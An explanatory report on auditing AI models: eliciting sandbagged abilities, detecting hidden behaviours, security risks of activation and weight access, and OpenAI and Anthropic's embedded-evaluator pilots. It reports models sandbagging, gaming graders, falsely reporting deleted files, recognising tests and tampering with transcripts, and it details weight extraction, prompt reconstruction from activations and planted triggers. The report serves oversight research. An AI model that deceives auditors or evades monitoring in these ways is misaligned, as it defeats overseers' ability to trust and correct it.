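For a task such as original research, the auditor may have no correct solution to train on. The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training favours the successful ones. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000.

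Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning by avoiding successful attempts. One model became less accurate on biology questions marked as an evaluation, even though the training rewarded accuracy. Ten steps of fine-tuning on good demonstrations then raised its accuracy on those questions from 80% to 98%. In a programming test, about 100 steps of training on correct solutions from a smaller model restored the hidden ability. An auditor who had tried only reinforcement learning could have greatly underestimated what these models can do.

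*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for cases where the available supervisors are weaker than the model. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then recovered the rest of the model's ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always led the model to exploit flaws in the grading. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, which gave the models few chances for subtle sabotage.

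The combined method also failed when a model could tell training from deployment, because the model could perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards. This is a particular worry for the coding model, which already recognises tests. After training it, the auditor should measure its performance on tasks that look like ordinary work as well as on ones that look like the training data.

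### Did the training teach the ability?

A worked solution can teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about fine-tuning in general, and noughts and crosses is a clear example. The opponent in Taylor and colleagues' test always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could succeed every time by copying the one game it had seen. Oak's result on the hacking puzzles is also ambiguous. Training raised its score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so at least 22 points came from something other than undoing the sandbagging.

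Whether the training taught the ability or revealed it matters more for some claims than for others. If the developer claims that nobody could get the model to break into networks even with a little training, a large gain from training on one example refutes the claim either way. If the auditor wants to accuse the model of sandbagging, the auditor must show that the model already had the ability before the training.

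The most direct control is to give the same training to an honest model of similar ability and subtract its gain:

excess gain = gain of the suspect model − gain of the honest model

If the suspect model gains 35 points and the honest model gains 10, 25 points remain unexplained. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* cites a study by Agarwal and Agarwal, who had no matched honest model and so couldn't tell whether their weak signal came from sandbagging or from the fine-tuning that produced the sandbagging. For a leading commercial model, a good match may not exist. An earlier version from the same developer would be similar, but it might be sandbagging too.

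Another control is to limit how much the model can learn. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information from a single example can often bring out much of an ability a model already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half of the performance gap it studied. So few weights can hold little of a new skill, which makes a large gain from training them good evidence that the model already had most of the skill.

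Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a similar idea to behaviour. They trained a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while changing only a fraction *p* of the trainable weights, then calculated

*R* = score after training the fraction *p* / score after training all of them

An *R* near 1 means that the small change was almost enough. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, though ordinary test prompts didn't reveal this. When only 5% of the trainable weights were trained, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had never found in the model. Training all the weights removed the difference, because the model then learned all three behaviours.

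The method also distinguished seven models with planted behaviours from the model they were built on, using examples that were only related to each behaviour. It succeeded on a separate set of models where ten prompt-based attacks had failed. An auditor could use it on the coding model by training the model on examples of false reports about deleted files, then comparing the result with that of training on an equally unusual behaviour that nobody suspects.

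But the auditor needs to guess the behaviour first, and the method doesn't reveal what triggers it. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm. The most revealing fraction varied, from around 5% in some comparisons to 15–25% in another. An auditor who tries many fractions and reports the one with the biggest difference will sometimes find a difference by chance, so it would be better to choose the fraction beforehand, using models with known behaviours.

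### The edited model is a different model

After fine-tuning, the auditor is measuring the edited model. If the auditor trains the coding model on examples of deleting important files and it then deletes them, the auditor learns almost nothing about what the customers' version would do. Conclusions about ability are more likely to hold for the customers' version, especially after a small edit, but a customer who can't retrain the model may never see that ability.

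The auditor should keep the original model and run both versions on the same problems. A third version, trained for the same number of steps on unrelated text, would show how much of any change comes from training itself. As with steering, the auditor also has to check that changing the weights hasn't just damaged the model. Damage could explain why scores fell after training against refusals.

### What a failed attempt proves

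If the coding model still solves only 40% of the hacking problems after fine-tuning, the auditor has shown that one procedure, with a given amount of data and computing power, didn't raise the score. Someone with better demonstrations might still raise it.

The auditor can test a procedure for recovering hidden abilities by running it on copies of the model in which another team has hidden an ability. If it recovers the ability in ten out of ten copies, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%, so it could still fail on about a quarter of such copies. The bound applies only to abilities hidden in similar ways, and a model that developed sandbagging by itself might be harder to unlock.

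It also helps to vary the number of training examples. Suppose the model solves 41% of the problems after training on one example, 42% after ten and 42% after a hundred. More examples of the same kind probably won't help much. If the scores were 41%, 48% and 55%, they would still be rising, and the auditor couldn't yet claim a ceiling. Even a flat curve can mislead, as it did when Jang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on their programming models, so the auditor should try a second kind of training before reporting one. The report should give the number of examples, where they came from, the computing power and the hours of skilled work, so that readers can compare them with what a determined attacker could obtain.

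## What security risks come with reading and with changing a model?

An auditor who can only read activations may still be able to work out some of the model's weights and reconstruct text that users typed. An auditor who can change the model could switch off its safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour, but the model itself stays altered after the session only if the stored weights change. The size of each risk depends on which numbers leave the developer's machines and which copy of the model the auditor works on.

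### How RUSI rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues published their Access–Risk Matrix in May 2026, after three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, and a "medium" one means that the access helps but is not the main route. These are some of the ratings:

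| Risk | Prompts and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting around safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium | Medium |
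| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues judge changing a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access overall, though they call their risk ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. These risks matter even if the auditor is honest, because someone else could steal the auditor's login details.

The "high" rating for theft by reading covers weights as well as activations, so it would be high even if activations revealed nothing. The same is true of accidental exposure, where one of the report's examples is Meta's LLaMA. Its full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta gave the model to approved researchers in February 2023. To judge the risk from activations alone, it helps to work out what someone could do with them.

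### Solving for the weights

Each layer of a language model contains several linear layers, which multiply a list of numbers by a grid of weights, *W*. Suppose an auditor records the list that goes into one of these grids and the list that comes out, for many tokens. If the inputs are the columns of *X* and the outputs are the columns of *Y*, then

*Y* = *WX*

and *W* is the only unknown. Take lists of just two numbers. If the input (1, 0) gives (2, 0), then the first column of *W* is (2, 0). If the input (1, 1) gives (3, 3), subtracting the first output leaves the second column, (1, 3). Two recordings have revealed all four weights.

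In general, the auditor needs as many independent recordings as there are numbers in the input, where "independent" means that no recording is a weighted sum of the others. With exactly that many, *W* = *YX*⁻¹. With more, the auditor can use least squares, which finds the grid that fits all the recordings best:

*W* = *YX*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹

Llama 3.3 70B passes a list of 8,192 numbers between layers for each token position. An auditor who records the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix that takes such a list could, in principle, recover the matrix from 8,192 token positions, which a single long document could supply. At 16 bits per number, the inputs take up about 134 MB. If the matrix is square, the outputs take up another 134 MB, and the auditor recovers 67 million weights.

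An auditor could not recover the weights of models A and B, the two coding models with identical recordings, because their two signals always matched, so the recordings weren't independent. Recordings varied enough to distinguish the models would also have revealed their weights.

### What the developer can hold back

To calculate a weight matrix, an auditor needs recordings of both its inputs and its outputs. Researchers usually record activations at one point per layer, and between two such points a model applies several matrices with nonlinear steps in between. The auditor could train an imitation of that part of the model but couldn't solve for its weights directly. Even the 3.3 terabytes of recordings that might be used to train a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.1 405B wouldn't include both the inputs and outputs of any matrix if they all came from one point. With recordings from both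 sides of a matrix, under 300 MB from each side could be enough to calculate it. A developer worried about theft should therefore consider which values the auditor can record before considering how many.

Releasing only the last layer's activations isn't automatically safe. The model computes its token scores by rescaling those activations and multiplying them by a weight matrix, so an auditor who gets the rescaled activations and the full scores has both the inputs and the outputs of that multiplication.

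Noise makes the estimate less accurate, but unevenly. With many more recordings than numbers in the input, the typical error in a weight is roughly

*σ* / (*s*√*n*)

where *σ* is the size of the noise in the outputs, *s* is how much the inputs vary in the relevant direction and *n* is the number of recordings. Suppose *σ* is 0.1, *n* is 100,000 and a typical weight is 0.01. Where the inputs vary by about 1, the error is around 0.0003, or 3% of the weight. Where they vary by only 0.01, the error is about three times the weight itself. Rounding the recordings to fewer digits has a similar effect. The auditor can average noise away with more recordings, but needs four times as many to halve the error.

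If the developer shares only probe scores, each recording shrinks from 8,192 numbers to one, and the auditor can't solve for *W*. But an auditor who can submit any probe can still recover the whole activation. A probe that gives all its weight to the first number in the activation returns that number, so 8,192 probes, one for each number, return them all. The developer would therefore also have to limit the number of different scores per token.

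Limiting the number of prompts does little by itself, since one prompt can contain thousands of tokens. Limiting the amount of exported data is more useful because it caps how much information about the weights an auditor can take. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 35 GB even when compressed to four bits per weight, so an auditor who exports 1 GB could recover at most about 3% of the weights at that precision. The same 1 GB is enough to train probes, since one averaged activation from each of 10,000 prompts takes up only 164 MB.

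### When an audit becomes theft

An auditor who reconstructed a grid could feed in an altered activation and calculate the result without permission to change the developer's model. If they also reconstructed every later layer, they could take a recorded run of the file-deletion test, suppress the test-recognition signal and see whether their copy deletes the files. An auditor can therefore answer causal questions from recordings that are detailed enough, but by then they have copied the layers. It makes little sense for a developer to forbid activation interventions on security grounds while exporting unlimited recordings from both sides of every grid.

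The copy would also be least reliable for some of the experiments the auditor cares about. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) analyses a small artificial network in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one grid could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. Someone who wants a working imitation can ignore those weights, but they may matter to an auditor who steers the copy into a state that never occurred in the recordings.

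Letting the auditor intervene on the developer's machines avoids much of this. If the auditor suppresses the signal in 1,000 runs and learns only whether the files survived each time, the results come to one bit per run, or 125 bytes in total. Transcripts would add perhaps a few megabytes. If theft is the only concern, letting the auditor change activations can be safer than letting them export activations, which fits the matrix's lower theft rating for changing internals.

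### How much outputs already give away

Outputs alone can leak part of a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by sending a model many random prompts and collecting the scores it returned. A model's final grid of weights turns the final activation, a fairly short list of numbers, into a much longer list of scores. Once they had more sets of scores than there are numbers in the final activation, every new set was a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent sets gave the model's width, and further algebra gave the grid.

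Commercial services didn't return all the scores, so the researchers used a setting that let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. They pushed a few tokens at a time into the top five, read their probabilities and used them to work out the full list of scores. For under $20, they extracted the whole final grid of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final grid of one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

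The extracted grid was correct only up to a change of coordinates, because the researchers never saw the activations. An auditor who records the final activations would avoid that ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of extracting this one layer and no obvious way to extract the next. Khilar's explanation for the difficulty is that different inner layers can produce identical outputs, so more queries wouldn't help. Recordings from inside the model remove that obstacle.

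Khilar also tested noise on a network of width 64. Khilar could still recover the width when the noise was about as large as the scores, but the error in the grid grew in proportion to the noise. A developer who adds noise may therefore protect the weights but still reveal the architecture.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that a model's output probabilities contain its final activation, up to a linear change of coordinates. A linear probe works equally well in the new coordinates, so an auditor who receives probabilities for enough tokens can probe the last layer without being given access to activations.

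Later work on extraction has not produced a way to steal a whole commercial language model through its outputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers weights from attention, the part of a layer that draws in information from earlier tokens, but in a simplified setting with no immediate practical implications. Part of a model can still be valuable. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes an attack that infers the weights of image classifiers from measurements of power consumption. It failed to extract all of a 21-layer network even with 200,000 measurements, but the early layers it did recover reduced the resources needed to train an equivalent network and made it easier to design images that the original would misclassify. The reduction may be smaller for a language model.

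An auditor might also collect a model bit by bit over several sessions. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) presents a defence against a similar attack, in which volunteers who each run part of a model save their parts at different times. The system repeatedly applies a random change of coordinates between neighbouring parts and cancels it in the next part, so the model's answers stay the same but old and new parts don't fit together. In tests on two small language models, making mismatched parts work together took at least 60% of the training data needed to train a model from scratch.

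This would be weaker against an auditor who chooses the prompts. The auditor could record the same 8,192 independent token positions before and after the change, then solve for the change of coordinates as they would solve for *W*. It would also inconvenience honest auditors, because a probe fitted in one session would stop working in the next.

### Recovering what users typed

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for standard language models with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. The proof doesn't account for the rounding of real activations, but the researchers found no matches in about 5 billion comparisons of prompts. An activation therefore identifies the prompt that produced it, at least in principle.

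One program recovers a prompt from a single layer's activations, given a recording for every token. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the recorded activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next. The method tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two most similar candidates. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, in an average of 28 seconds.

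The program needs the weights, both to calculate activations and to decide which tokens to try first. A read-only auditor could imitate it by submitting each guess to the model and recording the result. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt might take up to 128 million guesses, though using a language model to pick the most likely tokens first could reduce that number. Query limits are a much better defence against this than against solving for weights.

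Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe this threat in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. One of their attackers is a safety auditor who does the permitted work but secretly keeps the activations. Using the model's weights, the researchers reconstructed a 4,112-token medical question from the activations at the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The reconstruction scored 86.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of original tokens recovered with the share of recovered tokens that were correct.

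An attack that works without the model's weights is more relevant to read-only access than one that needs them. The attacker runs their own texts through the model, records the activations and trains a second model to translate activations back into text. With about 9,500 training texts, the reconstructions scored 90.75 on mental-health questions put to Llama 3.3 70B, but 60.44 on coding problems, which were less like the training texts. Only 2% of the mental-health questions were reconstructed exactly, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal most of someone's medical history.

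Dong and colleagues found that adding enough noise to stop the attack also reduced the model to guessing on a test of general knowledge. But they studied systems that pass the noisy activations on to the model's remaining layers. In an audit, the developer can add noise to the exported copy alone, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. The noise then affects the auditor's probes instead, and the experiment didn't measure how well they would still work.

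The privacy risk depends on whose text is in the recordings. If the auditor wrote the prompts, there is little to recover except any confidential instructions the developer added. Recordings of real use, which an auditor also needs, contain customers' text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should handle stored activations under the same data-protection rules as prompts. For real conversations, a developer could share probe scores or one averaged activation per conversation, which would prevent Nikolaou and colleagues' token-by-token search. An activation decoder can also reveal the prompt, so it offers less protection than it might seem to.

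### Changes that end with the session

Hurel and colleagues distinguish a jailbreak, whose effect ends with the session, from manipulation of the model, which persists and affects every later user. But their category for changing internals includes both activation changes and fine-tuning. They rate tampering as "high" risk because of poisoned training data, hidden triggers and the removal of safety controls. Steering a model by changing its activations during one run is closer to a jailbreak in how long it lasts.

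| Change | Who is exposed to it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting activations during a run | The auditor | When the run ends |
| Fine-tuning a separate copy | Anyone who can use that copy | When every copy is gone |
| Editing the weights that customers use | Every later user | When the developer restores the old weights |

A temporary change to a model can have permanent effects. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack, and an auditor might get the same help by steering a model away from refusals. Any instructions the model writes remain after the session ends. Similarly, if the auditor suppresses test recognition in the coding model while it is connected to a real company's storage, any files it deletes stay deleted. Experiments like this need disposable files and no connection to outside systems.

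Temporary changes could also spread through shared memory. Some services save time by storing intermediate results and reusing them when another request begins with the same text. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack called PromptPeek that exploits this reuse to reconstruct other people's prompts. If a server reused results from a steered run for a customer, the steering could affect the customer's answer. The developer can prevent this by keeping the auditor's stored results separate.

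### Changes that remain in the weights

The effects of fine-tuning last as long as the altered weights are kept, but they don't have to reach customers. If an auditor trains a separate copy of the coding model to delete files, that copy becomes dangerous, but the version customers use doesn't change. The main risks are that someone steals the copy, which no longer has its safeguards, or that the developer deploys it by mistake.

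Editing the weights that customers use is far more serious, because a malicious auditor could train the model to behave normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer would be unlikely to notice, because random samples of conversations almost never include a rare trigger. Further training might not remove the hidden behaviour. Hurel and colleagues cite research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survived safety training. They also rate changing internals as high risk when access continues after an audit, since someone with a forgotten account could keep altering the model.

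An auditor doesn't need that kind of access, because every weight-editing experiment described so far works on a copy. The developer can also compute a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file of weights, before and after the audit. If the two match, the stored weights almost certainly haven't changed, and if they differ, the developer can restore a backup. But the developer has no similar way to check whether somebody has kept a copy of the recordings, and can't take them back. RUSI's ranking therefore makes sense for access to the weights in use, but an auditor who steers an isolated copy and takes away only the results may pose less risk than one who takes away the activations.

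## What access do outside auditors get, and how is it arranged?

A developer can let an auditor steer or retrain a model without handing over the weights, for example by running the auditor's code on its own machines. In practice, outside assessors mostly get the ability to prompt models, along with the models' reasoning text, transcripts and internal documents. OpenAI took on four outside groups in November 2026. One, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The access described for the four groups doesn't include explicit permission to change activations or weights.

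### Approved operations

The most limited arrangement is an interface with a fixed list of operations. The auditor of the coding model might be able to submit a prompt, record one layer's activations, subtract a direction at a chosen strength and read the reply, without the weights leaving the developer's servers. NDIF's remote service already does this for models with public weights, and Microsoft's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o lets outsiders change a commercial model's weights through an interface. The technology is fairly mature, but a developer would have to add it to software designed to serve customers quickly.

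The auditor relies on the developer to carry out each operation correctly. One check is to record the activations at the first steered layer just before and just after the change. If the auditor subtracts 2 units along a direction *u* of length 1, the score *h*·*u* should fall by 2, apart from rounding. This would catch an honest mistake, such as steering the wrong layer, but not a developer who faked the recordings.

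A fixed list of operations also rules out experiments that nobody anticipated. If suppressing one test-recognition signal has no effect, the auditor may want to suppress two at once or patch in an activation from another run, but can't if the interface doesn't offer those operations.

### Running the auditor's code

The developer can allow more access by running code that the auditor writes, an arrangement Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. A script can train probes, patch activations or fine-tune a copy of the model, then return only the results. The developer will want to read the script before running it, because a malicious one could return weights disguised as results.

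If each round of script review takes two working days, a six-week audit has room for 15 rounds. The auditor can avoid some rounds by debugging the script on an open model first. The developer also learns from the review how the auditor tests for deception, and could use that to train a later model to pass.

Neither arrangement by itself supports a claim that the audited model is the deployed one. A script can compare a checksum of the weights it runs on with a checksum of the deployed weights, but the developer controls which files the script reads.

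### Rooms on the developer's premises

Auditors can also work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers. Their account permissions determine what they can read or change, so an on-site auditor might have anything from a chat window to full control of a copy of the model. They can also read internal documents and question the people who trained the model, which no interface lets them do.

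Developers now use this arrangement for embedded evaluators. It needs little new technology, but it takes a lot of staff time and only a few people can take part. On-site auditors can check deployment records to see whether customers are using the version the auditors examined. That gives some support for an identity claim, although the auditors still have to trust the records.

### Hardware enclaves

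A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor computes a hash (a checksum that is very hard to forge) of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. The developer and the auditor check the signed hash before they release the keys that decrypt the weights and the tests. The software then runs the tests and outputs only the results both sides agreed to.

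An enclave can let auditors read or change whatever its software supports. Unlike a code review, it can also keep the auditor's prompts secret from the developer, so the developer can't train the model on them.

Enclaves are commercially available, but very large models are harder to protect. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, so it needs more than ten chips with 80 GB of memory each, and the enclave has to protect the data that moves between them. Someone with physical access to the hardware may also be able to break the protection, which matters when the hardware is in the developer's own building.

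The signed record can include a hash of the weights. If the servers that answer customers also run in enclaves and report the same hash, the auditor has good evidence that customers are using the weights the auditor tested. If only the audit runs in an enclave, the auditor knows which weights they tested but not which ones customers use.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show that a specific set of weights produced an answer, without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the weights that in practice no other weights would match. It can then supply a proof with each answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve. These proofs could expose a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money, or an attacker who alters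 the text on its way to the user.

FlashProve is still a prototype. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only some of their weights for each token.) Proving every answer would be far too expensive at that rate, but a sample may be enough. Suppose the developer sends customers a million answers and the auditor then picks 300 at random for proof. If a substitute model wrote at least 1% of the answers, the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most

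0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If each proof takes as much compute as 95 ordinary answers, 300 proofs take as much as 28,500 answers, or about 3% of the compute for a million answers. The developer must keep whatever it needs to prove any answer later and must not know in advance which answers the auditor will pick.

The auditor also needs proofs for the answers collected during the audit, checked against the same commitment. Otherwise the developer could commit to the model that customers use but give the auditor a different one. Even with both sets of proofs, a missing safety filter could make the deployed system behave differently from the audited one.

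In principle, a developer could prove that a probe score came from the committed weights, since computing the score adds only a little arithmetic to running the model. This would help an auditor who receives scores and has no other way to check them, but it wouldn't give the auditor any new permission to read or change the model.

Read-only access allows an easier identity check, in which the auditor sends the same few hundred varied prompts to the audited and deployed models and compares the activations. Fine-tuning usually shifts them, so a close match in the last layer is good evidence that the weights are the same. However, the developer supplies both recordings, and someone could design an edit to the weights that changes nothing on ordinary prompts.

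| Arrangement | What the auditor can read or change | Cost and maturity | Support for an identity claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Whatever the developer lists | Some engineering; in use for open models | None by itself |
| Auditor's code | Almost anything the developer approves | Slow reviews; ordinary technology | Weak, because the developer chooses the files |
| On-site room | Whatever the account allows | Much staff time; in use now | Some, from deployment records |
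| Hardware enclave | Whatever the agreed software allows | Hardware on sale; harder for the largest models | Good if deployment uses enclaves too |
| Cryptographic proof | Nothing extra | 70 to 95 times overhead; prototype | Strong for the answers proved |

### Reasoning text as the usual extra

Beyond black-box access, leading developers have mainly given outside auditors the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes sharing reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception, sandbagging or evaluation awareness. Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, have used these traces in evaluations of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

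Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to reasoning traces matters. The model had reason to think high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. It still answered essentially everything correctly, so an auditor with only the answers would have found no sign of sandbagging. In the reasoning traces, 52% of samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The good scores are still reassuring, but they may not show what the model would do if it believed the threat was real.

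OpenAI's playbook covers claims about model capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models. It leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, where activation readings would probably help most.

METR used models' reasoning text in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. The access METR lists doesn't include activations.

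METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It didn't think they could make one very hard to shut down. Much of this depends on what the agents can do and how well a company monitors them, so documents and behavioural tests are suitable evidence. The evidence on motive is weaker, because a model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so.

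### An investigation without the model

The investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 had less material to examine. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The agents had tried to tamper with the transcripts, and METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of those it evaluated. It couldn't rule out having missed better ones.

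METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either. Henry notes that the word "activation" doesn't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. Activations recorded at the time could have provided evidence that didn't depend on text the agents were trying to alter. Without access to the model, nobody could record new activations or change them to test an explanation.

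Even with that access, the investigators might not have learned much. Henry cites a December 2025 post in which Google DeepMind researchers judged that most interpretability methods work poorly on large models carrying out long tasks in complex environments. After an incident, a developer could at least save the weights and enough of the transcripts to rerun the important steps.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test couldn't have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators' access before a release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days.

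### OpenAI's four pilots

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The first agreements, which OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's descriptions of what most of the assessors will do.

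| Assessor | What it will study | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |
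| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions to sample from, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, transcripts, selected internal tests and safety documents |

Goodfire has the clearest access to activations, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Someone paid to help fix training runs has a different job from an auditor who reports whether the company's claims are true, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

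Goodfire's independence is also complicated. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, backs it, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

The description of Goodfire's work mentions only analysing activations, though debugging a training run could well involve changing them too. METR may run "elicitation experiments", and Apollo Research gets tools and computing power for independent testing. The experiments and the testing could each include steering or fine-tuning, but neither description confirms this. Apollo Research will also assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If it can use only written reasoning, it can't find out how often models reason about subversion without writing it down.

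Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can run some of its own tools and ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers should therefore learn whether OpenAI granted access to activations, if Transluce asks for it.

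Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object to the narrow scope of the pilots. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

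Steering tools would be more useful than access to the company's Slack for evaluating a causal claim about test recognition. But an auditor could learn from staff conversations which experiments to run, or that the company had already run one and not published it.

### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic made a similar promise in September and chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include alignment assessments and safeguard tests, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

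Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce has accepted computing power, equipment and office space from OpenAI, but no payment.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. The term "employee-like" doesn't make clear whether they can steer a model, since a member of Anthropic's interpretability team can decode and change activations but someone in sales presumably can't.

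In November, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Internal records and interviews are more relevant to that question than activations. METR's access might support strong conclusions about the pace of research without showing whether a model behaves well because it recognises tests.

### Who controls what the public sees

Most of these agreements let the developer remove information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of important evidence that it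 could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but have to rely on METR's judgement about what it shows.

Under its agreement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal.

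Transluce has editorial control of its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For example, the public report couldn't include a finding that an internal model hid its reasoning. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management would see it.

The terms of METR's earlier industry report were weaker in that any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the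 companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the final report.

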